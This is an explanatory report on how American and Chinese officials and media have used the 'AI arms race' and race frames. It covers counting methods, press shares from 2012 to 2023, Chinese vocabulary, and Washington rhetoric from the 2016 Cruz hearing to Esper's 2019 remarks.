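# The AI arms race frame in American and Chinese official and media language

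## What the arms race frame is and how its spread is counted

Companies in the United States and China lead the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and since the mid-2010s many writers and speakers have described it as a contest that one of the two countries will win. The best-known version is the "AI arms race". *Mainframes*, a 2020 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, cites a 2017 Wired headline about a "new global arms race" and similar headlines from 2018 in The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg. Others say "battle for supremacy" or "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch alarmed the United States.

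Scholars use "frame" to mean a recurring way of describing a subject that suggests what the problem is and what to do about it. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) identifies economic, geopolitical and ethical frames as especially prominent in American AI policy and describes policy actors promoting them strategically. A senator who thinks of AI in economic terms will ask about jobs and growth, while one who thinks of it in geopolitical terms will ask who is ahead.

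*A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) restates four tests for identifying a frame that the communication scholars Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson set out in 1997. A frame must have identifiable ideas and wording, appear commonly in journalism, be easy to tell from other frames, and be recognisable to people other than the researcher. The third test is the hardest to apply here, because talk of an arms race overlaps with talk of a race, which in turn overlaps with ordinary talk of business competition.

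### Arms race, arms race frame, race frame

In international relations, an arms race is a military build-up in which rival states react to one another and arm faster than they normally would. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, under which the military spending of two or more nations must grow abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 25 percent. The standard examples are the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the Cold War.

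Scharre concluded that military AI did not qualify as an arms race by that measure. One estimate, now old, put American defense spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre's other objection, which does not depend on budgets, is that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile.

*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, also counts "latent" arms races, which are competitions over enabling resources such as semiconductors, computing power and talent. A struggle over chips is an arms race under this definition but not under Wallace's. In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) would replace the term with "geopolitical innovation race". They conclude from 34 strategy papers issued in China, the United States and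 the European Union that this term fits better, because states pursue wealth and status as well as security, work through networks of companies and universities, and cooperate while they compete.

The **arms race frame** is language that describes AI development as a military build-up between rivals, each reacting to the other. People can use this language whether or not an arms race exists, and this report is mostly about the language. In a 2019 Democratic debate, for example, the presidential candidate Andrew Yang warned that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now". As evidence, he cited China's access to vast amounts of data and its spending on research, but nothing about weapons (Pascal and Hwang, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*).

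The broader **race frame** covers any language that describes AI development as a contest someone will win, including the arms race frame. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, said that "the way to beat China in the AI race is to outrace them", then argued against European-style regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the sentence as an example of the race frame being used to oppose regulation. Cruz did not mention armies, and his recommendation concerned commercial developers.

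A search for the phrase "arms race" can miss statements that come close to the arms race frame in substance. For example, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in Lawfare, has said that "[m]ilitary AI is going to be a race" in which "speed wins".

### Who asserts it, who reports it, who rejects it

Pascal and Hwang quote Yang in order to disagree, as their title makes clear, but a computer counting the phrase "AI arms race" would still include their article. Counts should therefore also record **stance**, which is whether a writer or speaker asserts the frame, reports someone else's use of it, or rejects it.

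Most published counts do not separate texts that adopt the frame from texts that report or challenge it. For *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched American news sources for articles in which "AI" or "artificial intelligence" appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "superiority". One of their examples is a CBS News sentence in which the journalist was reporting a narrative, about tensions "stoking the narrative of an all-out artificial intelligence arms race". Likewise, the Cambridge anthology led by Harding (2026) repeats the phrase so that its contributors can challenge it.

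Some statements are hard to classify even for a careful reader. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, said, "There might be an artificial intelligence arms race, but we're not yet in it." Griffin, who was calling for more investment, denied that the United States was racing but implied that it should be.

CSET's *Mainframes* comes closest to counting stances. It sorts each use of its competition frame by purpose: motivation if the use pressed for change, explanation if it described the current situation, and critique if it found fault with the frame. Critique corresponds to rejection. The scheme has no separate category for reporting, so a news story quoting a general on the arms race and an analyst's own claim that there is one could presumably both count as explanation.

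Ignoring stance can reverse a finding about China, because Chinese officials often name an arms race in order to oppose it. *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021), in the state-run China Daily, described the aim of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) as "preventing AI becoming a new field of international arms race". The Chinese original of the ministry's submission to the United Nations, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), asks all countries, "especially major powers", to avoid misjudgment and "prevent an arms race" (防止军备竞赛). Scholars can also distance themselves from the term by putting it in quotation marks, as Zhu (2021) does with "AI arms race" in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a report from Tsinghua University.

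Stance describes language, though, and is weak evidence of intentions. A government arming as fast as it could would still have good reason to condemn arms races at the United Nations.

### The Chinese vocabulary

Five Chinese terms recur in the documents.

| Term | Pronunciation | Literal translation | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 军备竞赛 | *jūnbèi jìngsài* | armaments contest | arms race |
| 竞赛 | *jìngsài* | contest, match | race; also a sporting or school competition |
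| 竞争 | *jìngzhēng* | compete and contend | competition, including between firms |
| 制高点 | *zhìgāodiǎn* | controlling high point | commanding heights: the leading position in a strategic technology |
| 自立自强 | *zìlì zìqiáng* | stand by oneself, strengthen oneself | self-reliance: not depending on foreign technology |

Most of the relevant Chinese terms have no neat English equivalent, so a researcher who translated an English keyword list and ran it on Chinese newspapers would go wrong in several ways. 竞赛 can mean a race between powers or a mathematics contest, so 人工智能竞赛 may be an "AI race" or an AI competition for students. 竞争 is the everyday word for market competition and would pull in a good deal of business news. The list would also miss terms that express much of the official Chinese thinking. 制高点 ("commanding heights") is a military term for high ground that controls the land below,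 and it implies a contest without using any word for one. 自立自强 ("self-reliance and self-strengthening") contains no reference to a rival. An official who uses it may well have American export controls in mind, but a reader has to infer that from the context.

A subtler problem is that the search window holds more text in Chinese than in English. Twenty characters is the length of "AI and the arms race" in English, but it can fit a whole clause in Chinese. In its 2025 submission, China wrote in sixteen characters that countries "should not use AI to seek absolute military superiority" (不应借助人工智能谋求绝对军事优势). A translated search would count this as a hit because "AI" is a few characters from "superiority", even though China was urging countries not to seek it.

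These difficulties make it harder to test a claim that recurs throughout the debate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), holds that the race narrative "in its stronger forms is nearly exclusively promoted in the West". A translated keyword count could neither confirm nor refute that, so someone has to read the Chinese texts.

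### Counts, shares and ways of counting

Suppose that newspapers publish 2,000 articles about AI in one year, and 100 of them use the race frame. A few years later, they publish 20,000 articles about AI in a year, and 400 use the frame. The **count** has quadrupled, but the **share**, meaning articles with the frame divided by all articles about AI, has fallen from 5 percent to 2 percent.

Both numbers are correct. The count indicates how often readers come across the frame, and the share indicates how much of the conversation about AI it takes up. In *Mainframes*, CSET found that the number of articles with its competition frame grew after 2012, while their share peaked in 2015. The share can also fall because newspapers print more product reviews that mention AI, even if journalists use the frame as often as before.

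Both numbers depend on how articles containing the frame are identified. Keyword search is fast and easy to repeat, and it let Imbrie and colleagues cover 7.9 million articles. They then read a sample of 250 articles and found "only six" in which the search had missed one of the four frames they were tracking. Even that error rate matters because the frames were rare. The search had flagged 3,207 of 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, or 2.6 percent. If it missed another 2.4 percent, it missed roughly 3,000 articles, almost as many as it found. The sample is small, so the true number could be a good deal lower or higher. The trend over time may still be accurate if the search missed a similar proportion every year, but how common the frames were is much less certain.

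The alternative is a trained classifier, a program that learns from examples labelled by people. *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021), work done under contract to CSET, describes an early one for this subject. Annotators at an outside firm marked up about 19,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019, taken from Reuters, Defense One, Foreign Affairs and the LexisNexis news database. Their instructions defined the frame as any expression that presents AI development as a competition between two or more actors, including companies. Both "Great power rivalry focusing on technological supremacy" and a sentence about the Chinese company iFlyTek beating Facebook and IBM in speech-recognition contests counted.

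The definition excluded a sentence saying that the US–China "trade war" was making China stronger, because it was not about AI. It also excluded one about a company "under fire" and "besieged" by an American campaign, because those words describe what is happening to one actor and do not set two against each other. Even so, the annotators accepted a wide range of passages, including one about robots failing to get out of a car in a robotics contest, apparently because it contains the word "competition", which causes the same problem in English as 竞赛 does in Chinese.

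Two annotators working independently agreed on 97 percent of articles and 87 percent of paragraphs. The article figure slightly overstates how reliable they were, because only about 7 percent of the AI articles contained the frame, and two people guessing at that rate would agree on nearly nine articles in ten.

The software did much worse than the people. Its accuracy is measured by precision, the fraction of flagged items that contain the frame, and recall, the fraction of real cases that the program finds. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1. On whole articles the best F1 was about 0.33. One of the two best classifiers had a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.24, so nearly half of the articles it flagged did not use the frame, and it missed about three-quarters of those that did. Another model found two-thirds of the real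 cases, but about five in six of the cases it flagged were false.

On single paragraphs the best classifier reached a respectable precision of 0.76, recall of 0.87 and F1 of 0.81, but those paragraphs came from articles that people had already marked as containing the frame. In the full system, the paragraph step runs only on articles that pass the article step, which has a recall of 0.24. If the errors in the two steps are independent, the full system would find about a fifth of the relevant paragraphs (0.24 × 0.87). Ghosh and Loustaunau left identifying the purpose of each use, including critique, to future work, so the program did not separate Yang's use of the frame from Pascal and Hwang's.

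Their system is now outdated, and researchers can instead give an article to a large language model and ask whether the author endorses the frame. They still have to decide what counts as the frame, and there is no agreed definition. Zhumadilov notes in a conference paper, *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence*, that methods for measuring political frames "remain contested". In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) criticises inconsistent definitions in research on political metaphor. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the definitions and collections of articles match.

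### Three dates

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, announced the goal of making China the world leader in AI by 2030. Some in the United States took this as the start of a new technological competition, according to *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020). In October 2022 the US government greatly widened its export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that made such an impression that the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) named a period of Chinese policy after the company.

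## How often the press used the frame, 2012 to 2023

Researchers have counted how often the American press used the race frame up to 2020, but few counts cover later years. The two largest counts come from CSET, and in both, the frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before China announced its goal of leading the world in AI.

### Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs

For the first count, *Mainframes*, CSET searched just over 4,000 English-language articles about AI published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the American military news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. The paper's "AI competition" frame covered arms races and Cold Wars, as well as contests over territory ("supremacy in Europe"), contests over resources ("battle for talent") and any other rivalry ("two-man contest").

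Explanation was the most common of the three purposes, but motivation and critique increased over the period. Both were more common in Defense One, which runs opinion pieces alongside news, than in Reuters. Motivational uses were most often associated with people from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense in the United States, and with the French and Russian governments abroad. The Chinese government is not on that list, perhaps only because reporters writing in English rarely quoted Chinese officials on the subject.

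Ghosh and Loustaunau trained their classifier on articles that CSET supplied. They report that Reuters used the frame in 249 of 3,496 AI articles (7.1 percent), Defense One in 43 of 537 (8 percent) and Foreign Affairs in 1 of 55. The articles total 4,088, so they are almost certainly the *Mainframes* collection.

Reuters supplied 85 percent of the articles with the frame, so the trend over time is mostly a trend at Reuters. Defense One's 43 articles average about five a year, which CSET divided among three purposes, so a couple of opinion pieces could shift those proportions noticeably.

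### Four frames in 125,567 articles

The second count, *Contending Frames*, was far larger and relied on keywords. Imbrie and colleagues compared the competition frame with three others: "Killer Robots" (weapons that choose their own targets), "World Without Work" (AI taking people's jobs) and "Economic Gold Rush" (AI creating enormous wealth). They searched 325 American news sources in the LexisNexis database and found 125,567 articles from 2012 to 2020 that mentioned AI.

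The competition frame appeared in 1,702 of about 125,600 AI articles from 2012 to 2020. It was about as common in 2020, when it appeared in 1.3 percent of AI articles, as in the previous eight years taken together, when it appeared in 1.4 percent (974 of roughly 69,600). A chart of raw counts would show a surge in 2020 because 728 of the uses, or 43 percent, fell in that year, but so did about 45 percent of the AI articles (roughly 56,000, estimated as 728 ÷ 0.013).

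Part of the growth in AI articles may come from changes in the database. LexisNexis adds and drops sources over time, and Imbrie and colleagues did not adjust for this. They included outlets that appear only in 2020, although they say their main conclusions hold either way.

Within those eight years the share rose to a peak in 2015, fell, and then levelled out. The peak is hard to interpret because there were presumably far fewer AI articles in 2015 than in 2020, so it took fewer uses of the frame to move the share. The peak also came before the Chinese plan of July 2017, so alarm about that plan did not cause it.

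Campaigning against arms races may have contributed to the competition frame's 2015 peak. The Killer Robots frame also peaked that year, when it was almost as common as the competition frame. Imbrie and colleagues link the Killer Robots peak to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which was very active in the media at the time. Also in 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter warning against a military AI arms race. Its signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. News stories about the letter very likely put "AI" next to "arms race", so the search would have counted them under competition. Some of the competition frame's peak may therefore come from people rejecting the arms race frame. The published totals do not separate uses by stance, so this is a guess.

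### Whether the frame dominated coverage

Imbrie and colleagues write that the competition frame "predominates among the four frames under study". Its 728 uses in 2020 nearly equal the 734 uses of the other three frames combined. Over the whole period, it appears in 53 percent of the articles that contain any of the four frames.

In 2020, the keyword search found the frame in only about 1 in 100 AI articles. Many of the others were plain financial reporting, or announcements that mentioned AI only to say it improved a product.

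The ranking of the four also depends on the choice of frames and search terms. The researchers list other possible frames that they did not count, including one about surveillance and one about how easily AI systems break. The competition search included everyday words such as "battle", "conflict" and "competition". The search for World Without Work included some everyday words along with rare phrases such as "global useless class" and "employment polarization".

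Annotators who marked up the LexisNexis sample by hand found the competition frame more often than the keyword search did. Ghosh and Loustaunau report that 649 of the 9,984 articles contained it, or 6.5 percent, nearly five times the keyword figure. The annotators could find the frame anywhere in an article, not only within 20 characters of "AI", and they counted loose cases, such as a sentence about carmakers competing for engineers in Silicon Valley. The share was therefore somewhere between 1 and 7 percent, depending on how broadly one defines a race.

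The case for the frame's importance would be stronger if it considered where the frame appeared. Imbrie and colleagues give each source's approximate share of all AI articles, which allows a rough estimate of how often some sources used the frame. The New York Times published about 3 percent of the articles, or some 3,800, and used the competition frame 105 times, a rate of about 2.8 percent, which is twice the overall rate. The rate for Forbes was about 3.1 percent. Readers of either publication would have gotten a stronger impression of a race than the overall share suggests.

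Even so, competition was not the most common of the four frames everywhere.

| Source | Competition | Killer Robots | World Without Work | Economic Gold Rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR Newswire | 380 | 27 | 56 | 208 |
| Forbes | 230 | 43 | 81 | 96 |
| CNN | 119 | 55 | 58 | 17 |
| The New York Times | 105 | 121 | 79 | 7 |
| Politico | 32 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Fox News | 23 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

The New York Times used the Killer Robots frame more often than the competition frame, and Fox News more often presented AI as a threat to jobs. Politico, which writes for people who work in politics, used the competition frame far more than the other three outlets.

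### Companies racing companies

The largest source of the competition frame was PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, mostly for companies. It accounted for 380 of the 1,702 uses, or 22 percent. Two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, brought the share from press release services to 30 percent. Another 17 percent came from four outlets that write for investors: Morningstar, TheStreet.com, Investor's Business Daily and Seeking Alpha. Nearly half of the uses came from these announcements and investment news, where the competition is more likely to be between software firms than between superpowers.

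Companies make up 56 percent of the organisations mentioned in articles with the competition frame, and governments about 18 percent. Google is the most frequently mentioned organisation, and Donald Trump the most frequently mentioned individual. The percentages probably understate the geopolitical part of the frame because they count only organisations. A story about "China" and "the United States" might add nothing to the government count, while a passing reference to Google would add to the company count. Imbrie and colleagues note that the frame covers both geopolitical and business competition, and suggest that future researchers separate the two.

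The 1.3 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how common talk of a US–China race was. It is inflated by mentions of company rivalry, but it also omits the many uses that the keyword search missed. Which error is larger can't be determined from the published totals.

Imbrie and colleagues suggest that foreign policy specialists began to see AI as a competition between 2012 and 2015, and that this perhaps encouraged the general public to see it the same way. They use the *Mainframes* collection as evidence of what specialists thought, but it is weak evidence. Most of its articles come from Reuters, which sells its reporting to newspapers and broadcasters of every kind, and the one journal in it aimed at foreign policy specialists contributed a single article with the frame. The timing also counts against the theory. If specialists had led the public, the share of articles using the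 frame should have peaked later in the general press, but it peaked in 2015 in both collections.

### The Washington Post and the South China Morning Post

LexisNexis did not include The Washington Post or The Wall Street Journal, two of the papers that Washington policymakers are most likely to read. Two later studies cover both papers, but neither measures the frame as a share of all AI articles.

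Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A 'New Arms Race'?*, compared The Washington Post with the South China Morning Post, using 3,055 texts. They combined manual reading, an automated search for words associated with particular frames, and software that recognises the names of people, places and organisations. This let them examine how the two newspapers wrote about China and the United States in connection with AI, as well as whether the words "arms race" appeared.

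Both papers described AI as versatile and full of potential, but they differed over risk and conflict. The Washington Post was more critical of the technology, while the South China Morning Post presented it as a source of economic growth and global influence. A paper can write about a country's rising influence without describing an arms race, although "global influence" implies some competition.

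The South China Morning Post is a poor stand-in for the Chinese press, so this doesn't work well as a comparison of American and Chinese media. It is an English-language paper from Hong Kong, which has its own legal system and newspapers, and many of the paper's readers are business people and foreigners. Mainland papers such as the People's Daily belong to the Communist Party and exist in part to convey its line to a domestic audience in Chinese. The Post's coverage of AI is therefore weak evidence of what officials in Beijing want people to think.

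There is some evidence about the mainland press, though not about the race frame. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, summarises a 2024 study in which Van Noort found that state-aligned Chinese media steadily emphasised national pride and optimism and almost never discussed risk. Nguyen and Hekman found similar optimism in Hong Kong. But pride in Chinese AI is compatible with several official messages, including that China is winning a race and that there should be no race.

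### American reports on Chinese technology

Xie and Jiang (2025), in *Digital technology races between China and the US*, examined 2,106 reports on Chinese digital technology in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. AI was one of eight search topics. The others included 5G, big data and blockchain, so the collection contains a good deal about the telecommunications company Huawei. They assigned each report to one of four frames.

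| Frame | The New York Times | The Wall Street Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 278 (27%) | 251 (23%) |
| Competition | 396 (39%) | 615 (57%) |
| Cooperation | 71 (7%) | 36 (3%) |
| Confrontation | 274 (27%) | 185 (17%) |

Competition accounts for 48 percent of the reports, far more than CSET's 1.3 percent, but the two figures measure different things. Xie and Jiang began with articles about China, in which rivalry was likely to come up, and their scheme had no category for articles without a frame. Even a routine report on a Chinese company's cloud computing business had to go under one of the four headings. Xie and Jiang judged three-quarters of the reports neutral in tone.

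The Wall Street Journal seems to have used the competition frame much more often than The New York Times, but almost all of the difference comes from business rivalry. Competition between multinational companies made up 26 percent of reports in the Journal and 11 percent in the Times. Competition over digital technology, which is closer to the race frame, made up 30 percent of reports in the Journal and 28 percent in the Times.

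Xie and Jiang also recorded who put each frame forward. Companies did so most often, in 43 percent of the reports, compared with 31 percent for governments. In the remaining reports, it was mostly the newspapers themselves or academic experts.

Xie and Jiang say they cover January 2016 to December 2023, which would include almost fifteen months after the export controls of October 2022, long enough to look for a change. However, their yearly figures run only from 2016 to 2020, and those five years account for all 2,106 reports in the sample. Their coding scheme also has no categories for 2021, 2022 or 2023. Unless the yearly figures are wrong, the newspaper sample ends in 2020 and cannot show what happened after the controls.

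In the years covered, 2016 to 2020, the number of reports changed much more than their tone. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal together published 136 of these reports in 2016, 678 in 2019 and 487 in 2020. The share of negative reports in the Times rose from 20 percent in 2016 to 31 percent in 2017, then fell to 22 percent by 2020. In the Journal, it peaked at 17 percent in 2017 and ended at 11 percent. Neither paper's change in tone over the five years was statistically significant.

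Xie and Jiang nonetheless conclude that "techno-nationalism" became more prevalent in American coverage. They may well be right, but they did not publish yearly counts for the four frames, so the conclusion rests on their close reading of selected articles rather than on their counts.

### Older images of China

Counting how often the press used the words cannot show what readers associate with them. Kerry McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) argues that American coverage of the AI arms race draws on much older anti-Chinese images.

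The first of the argument's two parts concerns the "clash of civilizations", the political scientist Samuel Huntington's 1993 theory that culture would become the main source of conflict after the Cold War. McInerney finds the same idea in coverage that traces differences over AI to ancient traditions. In a 2019 article, the journalist Craig Smith linked China's supposed advantage in AI to Confucius and wrote that Chinese citizens accept controls "with a docility that surprises Western observers". In 2023 Lieutenant General Richard Moore of the US Air Force contrasted America's "Judeo-Christian society" with societies that have "a very different foundation". If the two sides differ this deeply, an agreement between them seems hardly worth attempting.

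The second part concerns the "Yellow Peril", the old Western fear of invasion or domination by people from East Asia. In the 1980s a version of this fear focused on Japan's car and electronics industries. McInerney argues that it has since moved to China and AI, and calls the result the "Yellow Techno-Peril". The comparison with Japan is the most persuasive part of the argument. Japan was a democracy and an American ally, so hostility to its success cannot have been only a reaction to a dangerous government. The hostility also reached people with no connection to Japan. In 1982 two men in Detroit beat to death Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, and blamed him for the loss of American car industry jobs.

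McInerney gathered the material in 2022 and 2023 while working on a timeline of arms race rhetoric for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies. McInerney received daily Google alerts for eight topics, including "AI arms race" and "China US tech competition", then skimmed the headlines, picked out the relevant articles and analysed their language.

This method can show that the images exist, that prominent people use them and that they resemble earlier ones, but not how common they are in articles about Chinese AI. The alerts were bound to find articles about an arms race, and there was no comparison group, such as coverage of AI in Europe or Russia. Several examples come from generals, executives and think tank presidents, so they show what newspapers quoted or published more than how reporters write.

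Some of McInerney's readings are debatable. McInerney takes a remark that Sputnik awoke America's "animal spirits" to mean that the writer sees the race as a biological struggle. Economists since Keynes have used the phrase for the confidence that leads people to invest, and the writer may have meant only that. China is also a one-party state and a military rival of the United States, so a reporter can describe it as a competitor without drawing on the Yellow Peril. McInerney accepts that criticism of the Chinese government's repression is legitimate, but objects to language that turns a dispute with the government into a conflict with the Chinese people.

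McInerney also describes a noticeable escalation in arms race language from 2017 to 2023, which seems to conflict with the flat share that CSET found up to 2020. Part of the evidence for the escalation is a count by Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding, who found fewer than 300 Google results for "AI arms race" from before 2016 and more than 50,000 by late 2018. Google's totals are rough estimates, and they don't show what share of AI coverage used the phrase. The two findings can both be true, because the exact phrase could have spread quickly while the much broader category of competition, which includes software firms and competition for talent, grew only as fast as AI coverage as a whole. Zwetsloot and colleagues also reported that LexisNexis was adding an article on the subject "virtually every week", or about 50 a year, while the database was taking in thousands of articles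 about AI.

### Coverage after 2023

A search found no press counts of the race frame that run past 2023. No one has published a yearly share for 2022, when the export controls were introduced in October, or for 2025, when R1 was released in January.

The nearest substitute, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), examines the morals of news articles about AI, not how often they used the arms race frame. It covers 8,924 articles from twelve English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, dating from January 2022 to September 2024. Piper and Pearman used two large language models to state the moral of each article and reduce it to a few keywords. "Risk", "skepticism" and "greed" were more typical of North American articles than of the rest, while "competitiveness", "progress" and "cooperation" were less typical.

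That is only weak evidence against the idea that the race with China took over American coverage after the export controls. "Competitiveness" may refer to a company's sales or to India's economy, and a story about America falling behind China could easily have "risk" as its moral. North American outlets were also more negative than the others in articles that had nothing to do with AI. When Piper and Pearman allowed for this general negativity, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. Their "China" category combines the South China Morning Post with the state-run China Daily, so it cannot show how mainland state media differ from a Hong Kong newspaper.

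## How Washington took up the frame, 2016 to 2022

Much of the race talk in the press came from quoted politicians, officials and executives. By the end of 2019, people in the Senate, the Department of Defense and the technology industry were describing AI as a contest with foreign powers, usually in milder words than "arms race".

### The Cruz hearing of November 2016

On 30 November 2016 Senator Ted Cruz chaired the first congressional hearing devoted to AI. His opening remarks, which his office published in full in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, mostly concern medicine, self-driving cars and economic growth. Near the end Cruz called the United States "the preeminent leader" in AI and warned that this could soon change, citing a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese internet companies now wanted to compete directly with American ones. He said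 that "ceding leadership in developing artificial intelligence to China, Russia and other foreign governments" would put the country at a technological disadvantage and could have implications for national security.

The word "race" does not appear in the speech. "Ceding leadership" implies a ranking that can change, which is enough for the race frame in its broadest sense, but Cruz described no military build-up and his evidence was commercial. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*, published ten years later, nevertheless dates Cruz's framing of AI "as a race with China" to this hearing. The article also quotes Cruz as warning of "grave implications" for national security, but the text from his office has only "implications". Cruz may have added "grave" when speaking.

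Other senators shared the worry, and the witnesses agreed that the United States had to keep its lead, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016). In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman spoke for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than a year old, and said that the country had "a lead, but hardly a monopoly". Chinese teams had just won the top categories in an image recognition contest. Despite this competition, he advised the United States to "compete on applications, but cooperate on open, basic research". He thought the country had got ahead by sharing its research. American laboratories published their discoveries, and he argued that this openness had drawn the world's AI researchers towards the United States and led foreign firms such as Baidu to open laboratories there.

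### China's plan, Putin's remark and two sales pitches

Cruz spoke more than seven months before China published its AI plan of July 2017. American anxiety about Chinese AI therefore predated the plan, but the plan gave anxious Americans a document and a date to cite. Defense Secretary Mark Esper said in 2019 that Beijing had made its intention to lead by 2030 "abundantly clear". The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress, took China's AI plans as proof that Beijing expected AI to "fundamentally reshape military and economic competition" in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter summary from its 2021 report. Esper and the commission both read the Chinese documents as plans for a contest with the United States.

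In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. Esper later paraphrased the remark without naming Putin, saying Russia had described AI as "the key to supremacy on the world stage". The remark suited anyone arguing for urgency because it described a contest with a single winner, and American speakers could attribute that view to an adversary.

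Some of the earliest people to describe an AI race had something to sell. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a sponsored article in The Atlantic by Booz Allen, a consultancy and defense contractor, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They wrote that the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. Because the article was sponsored, it is evidence of what Booz Allen and CSIS wanted readers to believe, but it is weak evidence of what The Atlantic's editors thought.

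According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman privately told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, so the comparison implied an arms race without naming one. Altman's claim was much more dramatic than what Brockman had told the Senate on OpenAI's behalf. One of the officials later concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch".

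Transformer criticizes the frame, and it chose examples in which the speaker stood to gain. Cruz, by contrast, was not selling anything in 2016. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe in the race, and a sincere believer could also have asked for money.

### The Pentagon: "competitors" on paper, a "race" on stage

In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI that did not name China. A day later the Department of Defense published a summary of its AI strategy that named China. FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* reported that Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan had approved the classified version in June 2018.

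The department wrote that military AI investments by "[o]ther nations, particularly China and Russia", "threaten to erode our technological and operational advantages" and to "destabilize the free and open international order". It said the United States had to adopt AI to "prevail on future battlefields". The summary describes military competition with "adversaries and competitors" but does not use the terms "race" or "arms race". Much of it covers routine uses of AI, such as predicting when aircraft parts will fail. The department also promised to discuss AI safety openly with other countries to reduce the chance of "misperception, miscalculation, or accidents".

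The press coverage was more alarming than the document. Axios's *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) said the Pentagon had presented Chinese intelligent weapons as "an existential threat to the international order", though "existential" was Axios's own word.

Nine months later, on 5 November 2019, Esper spoke much more freely at a conference of the National Security Commission on AI. *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* begins with the Gulf War, in which American forces used stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs to defeat Iraq within days. Esper said that "our adversaries took note" and had been trying to catch up ever since. In 2014, he said, Russian drones, cyberattacks and artillery had devastated a Ukrainian force in a few minutes, and now the United States had to respond. In his account, each side arms because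 the other has armed, which is the core of the arms race frame.

Esper's prepared speech included the line "We have to get there first" and cited America's response to Sputnik as a model. In the conversation afterwards, Esper said outright that "this is the space race", and later that "we're in a race" to reach "the end state quicker than the Chinese can".

The space race is an awkward precedent for the claim that whoever is first will dominate. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, and the United States still overtook it. Esper seemed to notice the difficulty, asking the audience to "set aside Sputnik". A month later Pascal and Hwang pointed out that machine learning is a collection of methods for everything from recognising objects in images to composing symphonies, and that it was "far from clear" what winning the race would mean.

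Esper asked technology firms for the kind of help Detroit's carmakers gave in the Second World War, when they became an "arsenal of democracy". Some people in the private sector had "raised concerns" about working on AI with the American military. Esper replied that armed forces would use AI whatever those people decided, and that the real question was whether to let "authoritarian governments dominate AI, and by extension the battlefield". He criticised companies whose technology or research was aiding Chinese surveillance. He also asked Congress for predictable funding, arguing that "[o]ur adversaries are not slowing down".

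One of Esper's quotations shows how Chinese official language could change in meaning when quoted in Washington. Esper quoted Xi Jinping as saying that China must occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". The Chinese phrase was almost certainly 制高点 ("commanding heights"). In a speech about future wars, "the high ground" could easily sound like a military objective.

### Congress and the National Security Commission

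The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, found that mentions of AI in the congressional record more than tripled between the 115th Congress (2017–2018) and the 116th (2019–2020). The count treats a passage about AI in hospitals the same as one about losing to China, so it measures attention to AI rather than use of the race frame.

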